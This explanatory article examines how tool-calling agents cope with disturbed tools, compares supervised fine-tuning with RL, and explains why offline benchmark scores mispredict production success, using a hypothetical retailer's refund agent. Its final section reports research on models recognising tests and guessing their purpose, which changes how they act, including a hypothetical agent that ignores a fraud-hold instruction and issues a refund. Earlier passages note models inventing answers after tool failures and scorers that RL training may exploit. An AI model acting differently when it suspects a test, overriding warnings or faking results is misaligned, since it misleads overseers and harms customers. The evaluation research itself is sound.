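Training on disturbed tasks did not measurably change accuracy on undisturbed ones. Accuracy improved most on tasks with misleading tool names and descriptions, and most of that gain came from training on that type of disturbance. In a separate experiment with smaller training sets, training only on noisy text and extra tools raised accuracy on misleading descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. When a training set of the same size also included misleading descriptions, accuracy rose to 30.3%.

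The improvement on service errors is more surprising. Service errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 points for ToolRL and 23.1 points for ToolRL-DR-Full, a drop about 27% smaller. But the drop was 23.7 points before any RL, so training on disturbed tasks mostly avoided the extra loss that ordinary ToolRL had introduced.

The result also varies by type of error. After timeouts, rate limits and rejected credentials, ToolRL-DR-Full was within about 2 points of the model before RL. It was better after server errors (47% compared with 40%) and schema mismatches (45% compared with 36%), which suggests that it learned something useful beyond keeping its original behaviour. The mixed version recovered at least as well as the full one, so training on more disturbed data did not help further.

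### Does the trained model retry more often?

Zhou and colleagues think training on disturbed tasks made the model more likely to try again when a call failed. Readers can check this against the paper's counts of different kinds of failure. Each model had 1,194 recovery turns, one for each combination of the 199 tasks and six errors.

| Recovery turn | ToolRL | ToolRL-DR-Full |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
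| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

ToolRL-DR-Full retried more often than ToolRL, making a call in 80% of recovery turns compared with 68%. Its calls were also slightly more accurate, with 52% correct compared with 47%. If accuracy had stayed at 47%, the additional calls would have produced about 66 of the 106 extra successes, so retrying more often explains more than half of the improvement and better accuracy explains the rest.

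Many of the wrong calls probably have little to do with recovery. ToolRL failed 72 of the 199 tasks even without an error. If it failed the same tasks after each of the six errors, those tasks alone would account for 432 failures.

The counts can't show whether the model learned to retry after errors or just became more likely to call a tool in any situation. Both would raise the score, because the benchmark never rewards a model for stopping. Yin and colleagues found that RL can make models call irrelevant tools when no suitable one exists, and a general tendency to call tools could worsen that problem in production. Testing ToolRL-DR on requests that no tool can fulfil would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

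Repeated errors would also test persistence better. Zhou and colleagues tested the ordinary ToolRL model this way, returning a timeout up to three times in a row. Accuracy fell from 47.7% after one timeout to 14.6%. They don't report the same test for ToolRL-DR, although the result would be directly relevant to their explanation.

Making tools fail during training would be a more direct way to teach recovery. The reward could then depend on whether the model retries when that is safe, checks first when it isn't, and stops when another attempt would be pointless.

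### Stronger agents and longer tasks

AgentRobustBench forces an error on every first call and then gives the model one turn to recover. This makes models easy to compare, but real services fail less often, and a real agent may have many turns to recover or make things worse. The frequency of each disturbance in real traffic is also unknown, so the average losses can't predict how often a deployed model will fail.

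Tests of other agents are more encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) injects faults with a probability of 0.2 into two benchmarks with longer tasks: τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files. A related public tracker scores agents by how well they keep their accuracy when faults occur. In Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the eight most robust agents have fault scores between 0.97 and 1.00. The range is wider in the university's *Robustness on GAIA*, where the lowest score among the top eight is 0.81, for an agent that solves only 22% of the tasks.

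These scores suggest that a capable agent with several chances to recover can often cope with occasional errors. They don't contradict the larger losses in AgentRobustBench, because the agents, tasks and fault rates all differ.

Agents still struggle with harder faults on longer tasks. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a set of multi-step tasks with problems such as changed specifications, failed calls and sources that contradict each other. Every task can still be solved, for example by retrying, using another tool or cross-checking the results. Agents that did well with reliable tools often failed these tasks. Hints about how to recover helped agents complete many of the tasks they had failed, while more computation helped less. This suggests that the agents often had the ability to recover but did not recognise what had gone wrong.

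Rule-based scoring adds errors to all of these comparisons. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), experts reviewed 496 tasks from four families of tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the automatic score on 92 of them (18.5%). The causes included incorrect stored answers and scoring that accepted only one route to a solution. AgentRobustBench takes some of its tasks from an earlier version of one of these benchmarks, and its treatment of rejected credentials has a similar weakness.

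A company can avoid some of these problems by building fault tests around its own tools. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) borrows from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. It lets testers choose the faults. The retailer could include one timeout where the refund failed and another where it went through, then check the customer's account as well as the model's tool calls.

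A test could also include a refund tool that reports success without paying anybody. Zhou and colleagues list such silent failures among the disturbances they have yet to add. These failures may be harder to handle than a timeout because the model receives no error message and has to find out some other way that the customer hasn't been paid.

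## Whether reinforcement learning transfers better than supervised fine-tuning

The ToolRL models recovered from service errors less often after RL than before, but that doesn't prove RL caused the decline. Their training tasks contained no service errors, and SFT on the same tasks might have reduced recovery as much or more. Similarly, the retailer's model keeps writing `order_id` after the argument's name changes, but any kind of training on 400 conversations that all use `order_id` could have caused this.

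### Separating RL from narrow training

Engineers can tell these explanations apart with three copies of the same model. They leave one unchanged, train one with SFT and train one with RL, using the same tasks and a similar amount of compute for both. They then test all three on the tools from training and on altered ones. If a failure appears only on the altered tools, engineers can infer a likely cause from which copies fail.

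| Unchanged copy | SFT copy | RL copy | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | RL |
| Works | Fails | Works | SFT |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Training on too narrow a set of tasks |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | A weakness that neither kind of training fixed |

There is some reason to expect SFT and RL to transfer differently. SFT examples usually show only successful work, so the model rarely sees a tool response that contradicts its plan. In RL, the model makes its own mistakes, sees the error messages and gets less reward if it ignores them. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) argues for such a difference, but *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu et al., 2026) points out that the earlier work did not cover tool use. The 2026 paper and two others from the same year do cover it.

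### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, compared the two methods on six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. They used three public datasets:

- **xLAM** has single requests that always need a tool, and over half need several calls at once.
- **ToolACE** covers a wide range of tools, and in 56% of its examples the right response is to make no call.
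- **Glaive** consists mostly of longer conversations, and 73% of its examples need no call.

They trained on each of the three datasets separately and tested every model on 1,000 held-out examples from each. A response counts as correct only if it reproduces every expected call. For SFT they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows their published scores averaged over the six model sizes.

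| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | xLAM | 73.7 | 87.8 | 83.2 |
| xLAM | ToolACE | 26.0 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| xLAM | Glaive | 44.1 | 42.5 | 44.4 |
| ToolACE | ToolACE | 26.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| ToolACE | xLAM | 73.7 | 75.3 | 62.6 |
| ToolACE | Glaive | 44.1 | 43.8 | 44.3 |
| Glaive | Glaive | 44.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| Glaive | xLAM | 73.7 | 64.8 | 76.5 |
| Glaive | ToolACE | 26.0 | 23.2 | 28.0 |

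SFT did better than GRPO whenever the training and test data came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, GRPO did better in five of the six combinations. Across those six, SFT scored below the untrained model five times and GRPO scored above it five times, though some of the differences are tiny.

The exception for GRPO is serious. After training on ToolACE, three of the six models lost 19 to 35 points on xLAM, while the other three improved slightly. Learning from ToolACE to avoid calling tools would lower a model's xLAM score, but that can't fully explain the drops, because Glaive has even more examples that need no call and GRPO on Glaive usually helped. Laskar and colleagues don't explain the drops. They report only one score per combination, so chance variation between runs may have contributed.

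They report that GRPO won 29 of 54 transfer tests, with an average lead over SFT of less than one point. But 18 of those tests used models trained on a mixture of all three datasets, so the models had already seen data like the test data. In the other 36 tests, GRPO had the best score outright in 25, and its median lead over SFT was 2.2 points. RL's advantage on unfamiliar data is therefore a little clearer than in the full set of tests, but still small.

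The comparison matched GRPO and SFT on data, but GRPO used substantially more compute per example. GRPO's reward also came from the scoring function used in the test. Both differences should have favoured GRPO, so SFT's lead on familiar data is more convincing and GRPO's lead elsewhere is less so.

The type of SFT matters too. When the researchers trained all the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model instead of using LoRA, its score fell from 88.0 to 80.4 on xLAM and from 30.4 to 22.8 on ToolACE. The ToolACE score of 22.8 is below the untrained model's 28.1, even though the training and test examples came from the same dataset.

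Broader data made the choice of method less important. Models trained on the mixture scored within about a point of each other on average, whether trained with SFT or GRPO, and they avoided the large drops in score from training on Glaive or ToolACE alone.

### Changing one thing at a time

Moving from one dataset to another changes the requests, the tools and the length of the conversations all at once. Lv and colleagues instead altered a single set of tools in controlled ways. They built 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, including one that finds a place's name from its phone number, and replaced the real names and numbers with random strings so that no model could answer from memory. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 6,000 tasks, once with SFT on all its weights and once with GRPO, with comparable compute.

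The untrained model solved 29.3% of the unaltered test tasks. The table shows the two trained models' results, averaged where the researchers altered several tools in separate tests.

| What changed at test time | SFT accuracy (%) | RL accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| A synonym replaces a tool's name | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| A random code replaces a tool's name | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| A tool's description now rules out its old use, and a new tool takes over | 49.8 | 68.7 |
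| A tool returns nothing | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| A tool returns an error | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| A tool returns an error that names its replacement | 57.4 | 89.1 |
| A tool returns an error that corrects one of the arguments | 57.6 | 83.8 |
| The tasks and tools move to a medical setting | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Irrelevant text surrounds the request | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| The tools work in the reverse order | 39.7 | 43.6 |

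The models differ most clearly in the error tests. The SFT model did about equally well whether an error named the replacement tool or gave no help, so it made little use of the message. The RL model scored 21 points higher when the error named the tool. In one example, the distance tool returned an error message with the new required value for its `mode` argument, 3. The RL model repeated the call with that value, while the SFT model misread the message and called a tool for looking up phone numbers.

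The SFT model also kept calling tools after their descriptions ruled them out. Its rate of calls to the old tool averaged 17.7%, compared with 3.8% for the RL model. Merely replacing names with synonyms did little harm to either model, which suggests that the errors came mostly from familiar names with new meanings.

Each model kept only about 48% of its original accuracy when the order of the tools was reversed. In training, a phone number led to a name, a name to coordinates, and coordinates to a phone number. The altered tools ran in reverse, and both models often followed the old sequence even though the tool descriptions explained the change.

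Both models also rarely declined to answer when a necessary tool broke and had no substitute. The SFT model tended to answer as if the tool had worked. The RL model usually acknowledged the error but often made up an answer anyway, in one case by assuming a distance of about 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues attribute this to a reward designed on the assumption that every task has a solution.

RL did worse than SFT when irrelevant text surrounded the request. Its accuracy dropped by 30 points, while SFT's dropped by 7. This matters to the retailer because customers often explain why they bought something before they ask for a refund. The researchers don't identify a cause, and the result comes from one pair of models.

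The gap between the methods also partly reflects what each model saw in training. The SFT examples contained no failed calls. The RL model got practice with errors because its own failed calls returned basic error codes. Judging by Laskar and colleagues' experiment, training all the weights may have put SFT at a further disadvantage.

Lv and colleagues tested the first of these explanations by adding disturbed examples to the SFT data, which taught the model how to respond when tools were renamed, returned corrections or failed permanently. When these examples made up 30% of the data, the loss from a misleading old tool fell from 50.4% to 4.1%, and the model declined 99.6% of impossible tasks, up from 0.2%. It still completed solvable tasks, so it had not simply learned to refuse. SFT can therefore produce much of the flexibility seen with RL if the examples include the right conditions.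 Disturbed tasks similarly made ToolRL-DR more robust within RL.

The study covers one model and one small family of tools, but the same general patterns appeared when the researchers replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both models.

### Different definitions of the same tools

A company can also change how a model calls its tools without changing what the tools do. The retailer could replace all its separate functions with one general tool, and the refund call would become:

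```json
{"name": "execute", "arguments": {"operation": "issue_refund", "issue_refund::order_ref": "A1043", "issue_refund::amount": 25.00}}
```

The customer would get the same refund. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, use the term "schema bias" for differences in success between equivalent definitions like these. They wrote 32 versions of 168 simulated functions, such as setting a thermostat or adding a calendar event, and checked that every version could carry out the same actions. They gave nine open models the same 2,748 requests under each version, and tested two closed models on 13 of the versions.

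Success rates ranged from zero to 97%, depending on the model and the version. Renaming functions or removing their descriptions usually lowered success rates only slightly, but merging functions or spreading one action over several calls often lowered them a lot. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 77% of requests with the original tools and 36% with one merged tool, mainly because it kept calling functions by their original names. When the harness accepted those calls and ran the corresponding functions, the model regained 38 of the 41 percentage points it had lost.

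Newer models handled redefined tools better, but not reliably. Qwen3.5-27B lost about one point with the merged tool shown above, but its success rate fell from 84% to 20% when the merged tool instead took its arguments in a single nested object. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, also uses this layout. The scores of the closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, also changed by 32 points each between equivalent definitions.

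### Repairing schema bias through training

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests, using either the original tools only or a rotation of seven versions of the tools. The table shows the change from the untrained model in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The rotation included every version in the table except the one that merges each class of functions, such as all the climate controls, into a single tool.

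| Version of the tools | Untrained success | SFT, original only | SFT, seven versions | RL, original only | RL, seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 77% | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| One tool for all functions | 36% | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| One tool per class | 66% | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Several calls to complete one action | 28% | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| An extra call to look up one argument | 77% | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
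| A call to list the functions before using them | 7% | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

More training with the original tools, whether by RL or SFT, did little to improve success on the hardest versions. Including those versions in training helped a great deal. RL did not lower success on the easier versions, but SFT lowered it on several of them, including the original tools.

SFT's harm on the easier versions is less certain than the averages suggest. Across four SFT runs on the seven versions, success with the original tools ranged from 42% to 84%, so at least one run beat the untrained model. In a separate SFT experiment with 1,000 examples, average success was 57% when the requests followed a template and 71% when they read like ordinary speech. The main comparison used templates, so more natural requests might have narrowed the gap with RL.

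RL on one version of a task can also make a model worse at another. When the researchers trained only on the version that needs several calls per action, success on the argument-lookup version fell from 77% to 63%. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented this loss. But when they trained on a mix of versions, success on the function-listing version was only 25% with the same penalty, compared with 75% without it.

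RL also transferred better when the harness rejected invalid calls. After training on the several-call version in a strict harness, a model succeeded on 49% of requests with the function-listing version, which it had never seen. A model trained in a harness that ran invalid calls anyway succeeded on 8%, about the same as before training. These are single runs, but the results lend some support to Ronacher's suspicion that a harness that tolerated invalid calls led to the invented fields in Pi's edit tool.

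Neither method has produced a model that handles new definitions in general. Liu and colleagues trained another SFT model on seven kinds of change. Success rose by 14.6 points on those changes and 8.8 points on new combinations of them, but fell by 2.4 points on new kinds of change to individual tools. They did not repeat this test with RL. On versions of four existing benchmarks, the RL model gained an average of 3.0 points on the trained versions and 0.3 on the rest.

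For some versions, an instruction is an easier fix than training. One sentence telling the model to list the functions first raised success on one version from 7% to 52%, but it raised success by only 6 percentage points on the version that needs several calls per action.

### When RL adds something after SFT

Companies often use SFT first and then RL, so they aren't always choosing between the two. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* examines this sequence for structured generation, where the output has to follow a set format, and controls for task difficulty. It concludes that room for improvement after SFT is not enough on its own for RL to help.

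One likely reason is that GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. For a model that passes a task with probability p, the share of groups of eight with mixed results is:

share of mixed groups = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a lot of room to improve, but only 8% of its groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. That share is 99% at a 50% success rate and 34% at 95%. RL after SFT should therefore work best on tasks the model can do sometimes, rather than on those with the lowest scores.

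The other experiments give mixed results for running SFT before RL. Laskar and colleagues found that SFT followed by GRPO was rarely the best option, although they gave each stage only half the data. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, RL after SFT on mixed tool versions raised success with the original tools from 70% to 81% and with the several-call version from 50% to 67%. RL without SFT reached about the same final scores. The main benefit of starting with SFT was that the model learned the difficult versions even with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

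Whether SFT or RL scores higher can also depend on the test. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on simulated airline tasks they had generated. On held-out tasks of the same kind, SFT beat RL by 39.6 points. On the airline part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, RL beat SFT by 9.7 points, and SFT followed by RL beat SFT alone by 10.8 points.

### Which failures the training method can explain

In Lv and colleagues' tests, RL models did better than SFT models with renamed tools, changed descriptions and errors that explain how to fix a call. This evidence doesn't point to RL as the main cause of failures in those situations. If the retailer's model still writes `order_id` after a clear error, the engineers should first check whether its training included a changed tool or a rejected call. Switching from RL to SFT with the same 400 conversations would probably not help.

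Failures with unfamiliar ways of calling a tool are stronger evidence that the training data is too narrow. RL and supervised fine-tuning both fixed failures on the versions used in training, but neither has shown much ability to handle new kinds. Both models also kept to the sequence from training when the order of the tools changed. RL may reduce the side effects of training on only a few versions, but the training data still needs to include the others.

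With both SFT and RL, models mishandle impossible requests because their training lacks examples of them. Lv and colleagues taught an SFT model to decline such requests by adding examples to its training data, and Shi and colleagues got a similar result in RL training by adding unsolvable maths problems.

Long, cluttered requests are the clearest case in these comparisons where RL itself may cause the failure, because SFT on the same tasks held up much better. The result hasn't been repeated with other models, but the retailer could still treat it as a reason to test its own RL model on customers' full messages, including the parts unrelated to the refund.

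SFT therefore only tends to memorise, and RL only tends to generalise. Models trained with RL often kept more of their accuracy when names, error messages or settings changed, but they also repeated old sequences of calls. Models trained with SFT generalised well when their training examples were varied enough.

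## Why an offline score can mispredict production success

SFT and RL can each make a model better at some requests and worse at others, so the overall effect on customers depends on how often each kind of request arrives. Benchmark builders set the mix of requests when they choose the tasks, and live traffic may have a different mix.

### The same model under three mixes of traffic

Suppose the retailer sorts its traffic into kinds of request and knows how often the model succeeds at each. Overall success is then:

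overall success = (share of kind 1 × success rate on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × success rate on kind 2) + …

The shares add up to 1. Drift changes the shares, while fine-tuning changes the success rates, often by different amounts for different kinds.

The figures below are invented. Each success rate is the percentage of requests that the model resolves correctly. This differs from the retailer's rubric score, because a reply can meet 84% of the rubric's criteria and still leave the customer without a refund.

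| Kind of request | Success before RL | Success after RL | Share of benchmark | Share at launch | Share after drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the rubrics | 60% | 85% | 95% | 70% | 35% |
| Unanticipated | 55% | 45% | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Changed or failing tools | 50% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 30% |

The tuned model's benchmark score is (0.95 × 85) + (0.05 × 45) + (0 × 30) = 83%. The other results are calculated the same way.

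| Mix | Before RL | After RL | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 59.75% | 83% | +23.25 |
| Launch | 58% | 71.5% | +13.5 |
| After drift | 55.25% | 54.5% | −0.75 |

At launch, the tuned model falls 11.5 points short of its benchmark score but is still much better than the model it replaced. After the mix of requests drifts, it is slightly worse than the old model, even though its weights and its success rate on each kind of request haven't changed. If the engineers rerun the benchmark, they will get 83% again.

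The tuned model loses 28.5 points between the benchmark and the drifted traffic, while the untuned model loses only 4.5. The untuned model is about equally good at every kind of task, so a change in the mix hardly affects its score, whereas the tuned model's success rates range from 30% to 85%.

A steep fall in production doesn't prove that RL harmed the model. If training had raised the success rate on covered requests to 85% and left the other two rates unchanged, the tuned model would score 83.5% on the benchmark and 64% after drift. Despite that 19.5-point fall, it would still beat the untuned model by 8.75 points.

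### The break-even point

Let g be the gain on covered requests, d the average loss on all other requests, and u the share of traffic that those other requests make up. The tuned model's overall advantage is:

advantage = g(1 − u) − du

This equals zero when:

u = g / (g + d)

In the example, g is 25 points. After drift, unanticipated requests make up 35% of traffic and tool problems make up 30%, so the average loss on these requests is (35 × 10 + 30 × 20) / 65, or about 14.6 points. The break-even share is 25 / 39.6, or about 63%, and the actual share is slightly higher, at 65%. The break-even share would be 71% if all these requests were unanticipated ones and 56% if they were all tool problems. If training does no harm on the other requests, there is no break-even share, and a change in the mix alone can't make the tuned model fall behind.

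So far every failure has counted the same, but some may cost the retailer more than others. A false message that money is on its way probably costs more to put right than an incomplete answer about delivery. At launch, the tuned model fails less often overall than the untuned model, but more often when a tool breaks (70% of the time instead of 50%). If each failure when a tool breaks costs more than 7.75 times as much as any other failure, the untuned model is already cheaper at launch.

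*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a small real case of uneven gains. Qwen3-4B was trained with RL on about 700 multi-turn examples and tested on BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Its score on single-turn requests contributed by real users rose from 79.3% to 80.7%, but its score on multi-turn tasks fell from 22.7% to 15.9%, despite the multi-turn training. If a company's traffic consisted of these two kinds of task, the tuned model would be worse overall once multi-turn tasks passed 17% of the total (1.4 / (1.4 + 6.8)).

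That result comes from one training run. The researchers suspect errors in the multi-turn examples and found that the examples had little in common with the benchmark's tasks. RL did raise the multi-turn score with a different, more carefully filtered set.

### What reweighting cannot fix

If the retailer knows the success rate on each kind of request, it can correct the prediction by replacing the benchmark's shares in the formula with those from its traffic logs. In the example, this would have given 71.5% before launch, with no new tests.

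The benchmark has few or no examples of the requests that become more common. If it contains 100 conversations, only five are unanticipated requests. A 45% success rate measured on five conversations has a standard error of about 22 points, so it is nearly useless. The benchmark has no conversations with tool problems, so the success rate on those could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even if the engineers knew the other two rates exactly, the tuned model's overall success rate after drift could be anywhere between 45.5% and 75.5%.

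Even without the missing rate, the engineers can work out how much worse the tuned model would have to be at tool problems to lose its overall lead. After drift, its advantage on the first two kinds of request adds 5.25 points to that lead. Tool problems make up 30% of traffic, so the tuned model stays ahead unless it is more than 17.5 points worse at them (5.25 / 0.3). A few dozen tests with broken tools would give the engineers some idea of whether the model is near that limit.

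Some kinds of request are missing from an offline test because nobody thought of them, and others because they are hard to score. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that stored tests with mechanical scoring favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and so overstate what models can do. Naam is a commentator writing about forecasts of AI progress, not fine-tuned models, but the retailer's engineers are also tempted to favour tasks that are easy to score. A refund of a known amount is much easier to score than a conversation with somebody whose relative has died. OpenAI acknowledges a related bias in traditional safety tests, whose designers tend to look for particular kinds of bad behaviour in contexts where it has already occurred. This makes the results less informative about how common such behaviour is across all of a model's use.

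The mix of requests can also change within a single kind. Suppose three quarters of the covered requests concern late parcels, where the tuned model succeeds 95% of the time, and the rest concern partial refunds, where it succeeds 55% of the time. Together these give the 85% in the table. If partial refunds grow to half of the covered requests, the rate falls to 75%, and an engineer who reweights only the three broad kinds will miss the drop. Finer categories would help, but each would have fewer test conversations.

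Reweighting also assumes that the benchmark's stored answers are still correct, but some will be wrong after the retailer shortens its returns period. If a tenth of covered requests depend on the old limit and the tuned model now gets all of them wrong, its true success rate on covered requests drops from 85% to 76.5%. The benchmark score stays at 85% until someone corrects the stored answers, and multiplying it by a more accurate share doesn't help.

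The shares may also depend on which model is running, because users adapt to it. Last month's logs contain what people asked the old model. Customers who learned that the chatbot couldn't change an address may start asking again if the new model seems more capable.

### Errors that compound over many steps

A benchmark of single tool calls can mispredict longer tasks even when its mix and its answers are right. Suppose a task needs n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent of each other:

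task success = pⁿ

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

If a changed tool lowers success per step from 98% to 95%, a single-step test shows a three-point drop, which an engineer might attribute to chance. On a 20-step task, success drops by 31 points. A single-step benchmark can also understate the benefit of RL, because raising success per step from 95% to 98% nearly doubles success on 20-step tasks.

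Real agents don't fit the formula exactly, partly because they can notice a mistake and correct it. If a model repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective success per step is p + (1 − p)r. Compare two invented models:

| Model | Right first time | Mistakes repaired | Effective success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 20% | 96.8% | 52% |
| B | 94% | 60% | 97.6% | 62% |

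A test that scores only the first attempt at each call would rank A above B, even though B completes more of the long tasks. RL made at least two of the ToolRL models more like A. Their first calls improved, but they became worse at recovering from errors.

Mistakes also tend to cluster, which makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. It averages 95% per step, and the table gives a 36% success rate for 20 steps at that average. But the model would actually finish all of the 20-step tasks in the first half and 12% of those in the second, or 56% overall. The average success rate per step is not enough to predict how many long tasks a model will finish, so engineers have to test whole tasks.

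BFCL's own results show how poor a guide short tasks can be. Liu, Qian and colleagues compare several models from 2025, including these four.

| Model | Single-turn score | Multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, with BFCL's default prompt | 83.9 | 22.7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 83.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 53.2 | 45.4 |

The top three models score within a point of each other on single-turn requests but almost 60 points apart on multi-turn tasks. Compounding errors can't fully explain this gap, because the multi-turn tasks also differ from the single-turn ones. A multi-turn score of 2.1 looks more like a mismatch between the model and the test's format than ordinary mistakes adding up, though the paper doesn't investigate this.

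### Faults in the tests themselves

Small choices in how engineers run a test can change the score as much as training does. Liu, Qian and colleagues at Amazon ran open models on BFCL, changing one part of the set-up at a time. Changing the random seed, the number that determines which of its possible outputs a model produces, hardly affected single-turn scores. Multi-turn scores were more sensitive to several set-up choices.

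| Change to the set-up | Effect on the multi-turn score |
|---|---|
| A different random seed | Up to about 3 points |
| Earlier messages kept separate instead of pasted into one user message | Gain of 6 to 8 points |
| The model's earlier reasoning kept in the history | Gain of 2 to 5 points |
| A stronger system prompt (Qwen3-4B) | Gain of 14.5 points |

The random seed affects results more in longer conversations because a small early difference changes the calls that follow. Published results often come from a single run, so a multi-turn gain of two or three points may be due entirely to chance.

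The next two choices affect how the harness presents the conversation so far. A company might test its model with the full history, then drop the earlier reasoning in production to save tokens, so the benchmark score would come from a set-up that customers never use.

The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, had the largest effect. Adding four notes to it raised Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score from 22.7 to 37.2. The notes instructed the model to stop once the request is complete, check each tool's required arguments, split up complex requests, and learn from error messages before retrying. The first two notes alone produced most of the gain. Repeating the default prompt twice, to match the length, made almost no difference.

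Part of the gain may come from the call format rather than the notes, though. The published default prompt requires a bracketed list of function calls, while the stronger prompt requires JSON between markers. The JSON format may suit the model better, and the paper doesn't separate its effect from that of the notes.

After RL, the model scored 39.4, which is 16.7 points higher than the untuned model with the default prompt but only 2.2 points higher than the untuned model with the stronger prompt. If a company gives its tuned model a carefully written prompt and the untuned model the default one, it will credit RL with improvements that a few sentences in the prompt could have produced. The fair baseline is the untuned model with the best prompt the engineers can find for it.

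RL's gains can still extend beyond the benchmark. On ACEBench, a separate test of tool use, the trained model scored 77.5 and the untrained one 65.4, both with ACEBench's default prompt. The model's score also rose from 74 to 92 on requests for which the available tools were irrelevant, so this training didn't produce the tendency to call irrelevant tools that Yin and colleagues observed.

The evidence for transfer is a little weaker than those scores suggest. The first RL model scored only 66.0 on ACEBench. The researchers then trained a second model from scratch, with about 6,000 examples instead of 2,600 and a shorter limit on prompt length, and it scored 77.5. They appear to have adopted the second training setup after seeing the first ACEBench score, so the benchmark was no longer a fully independent test.

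Scoring mistakes, like those that the experts in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found, distort results in a different way. If a scorer wrongly rejects a share a of correct attempts and wrongly accepts a share b of incorrect ones, and does so equally for both models, then:

measured gain = true gain × (1 − a − b)

If a scorer wrongly rejects 10% of successes and wrongly accepts 10% of failures for both models, a true gain of 20 points appears as 16. Equal error rates like these shrink a real improvement but can't create a false one. Errors that favour the tuned model can make it look better when it isn't. Suppose both models truly succeed 60% of the time and the scorer accepts every correct attempt. If it also accepts 10% of the untuned model's failures and 30% of the tuned model's, the measured scores are 64% and 72%. RL against a similar scorer tends to increase the share of failures that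 the scorer accepts.

### When the model guesses what the test is for

All of these explanations assume that the model acts the same way in a test as it would with a real customer. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can break that assumption. The usual worry is that this recognition makes the model behave better, so its test score is too high.

An offline score can also underestimate production success. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. They compared six models' success in a safety test with their success in comparable production situations. According to the news outlet Infobae, the test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the production cases came from anonymised logs of Codex,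 OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reported that all six models scored lower in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, the models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases. But recognising the test doesn't appear to explain the lower scores by itself, because performance didn't change significantly when Hsu and Arnesen told the models that they were being evaluated.

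What the models thought the test was for mattered much more. Some guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings. Others thought it was about prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in the text that a model reads, and that they should therefore resist the instruction. Infobae gives these success rates:

| What the model inferred | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The test is about respecting warnings | 61.3% |
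| The test is about resisting injected instructions | 22.8% |
| All attempts together | 46.1% |

If the retailer's model wrongly guesses that it is being tested, it could take the wrong action. Suppose an order carries an instruction not to issue a refund until the fraud team has finished its checks. The model will wait if it takes the instruction at face value, but if it treats it as a test of whether it obeys stray instructions, it may ignore it and issue the refund.

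The success rates in the table show only an association, since a confusing test case could cause both a wrong guess and a wrong action. A separate experiment gives better evidence, because success rates moved substantially in opposite directions when the researchers stated the correct objective or an incorrect one. A model's beliefs about a test can therefore change its score, but the published figures don't show how much of the gap between offline scores and production success comes from those beliefs.

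The choice of cases could account for some of the remaining gap. A constructed test can only approximately match real coding sessions, as the study acknowledges, and OpenAI describes its alignment tests as environments designed to elicit known misbehaviour. If the warnings in the test were harder to interpret than those in ordinary Codex sessions, the models would score lower in the test even if none of them recognised that it was a test. This would be another case of the traffic-mix problem, but with too many difficult cases in the test instead of too few.

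Written reasoning is also an imperfect measure of what a model has recognised, because a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic is concerned that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

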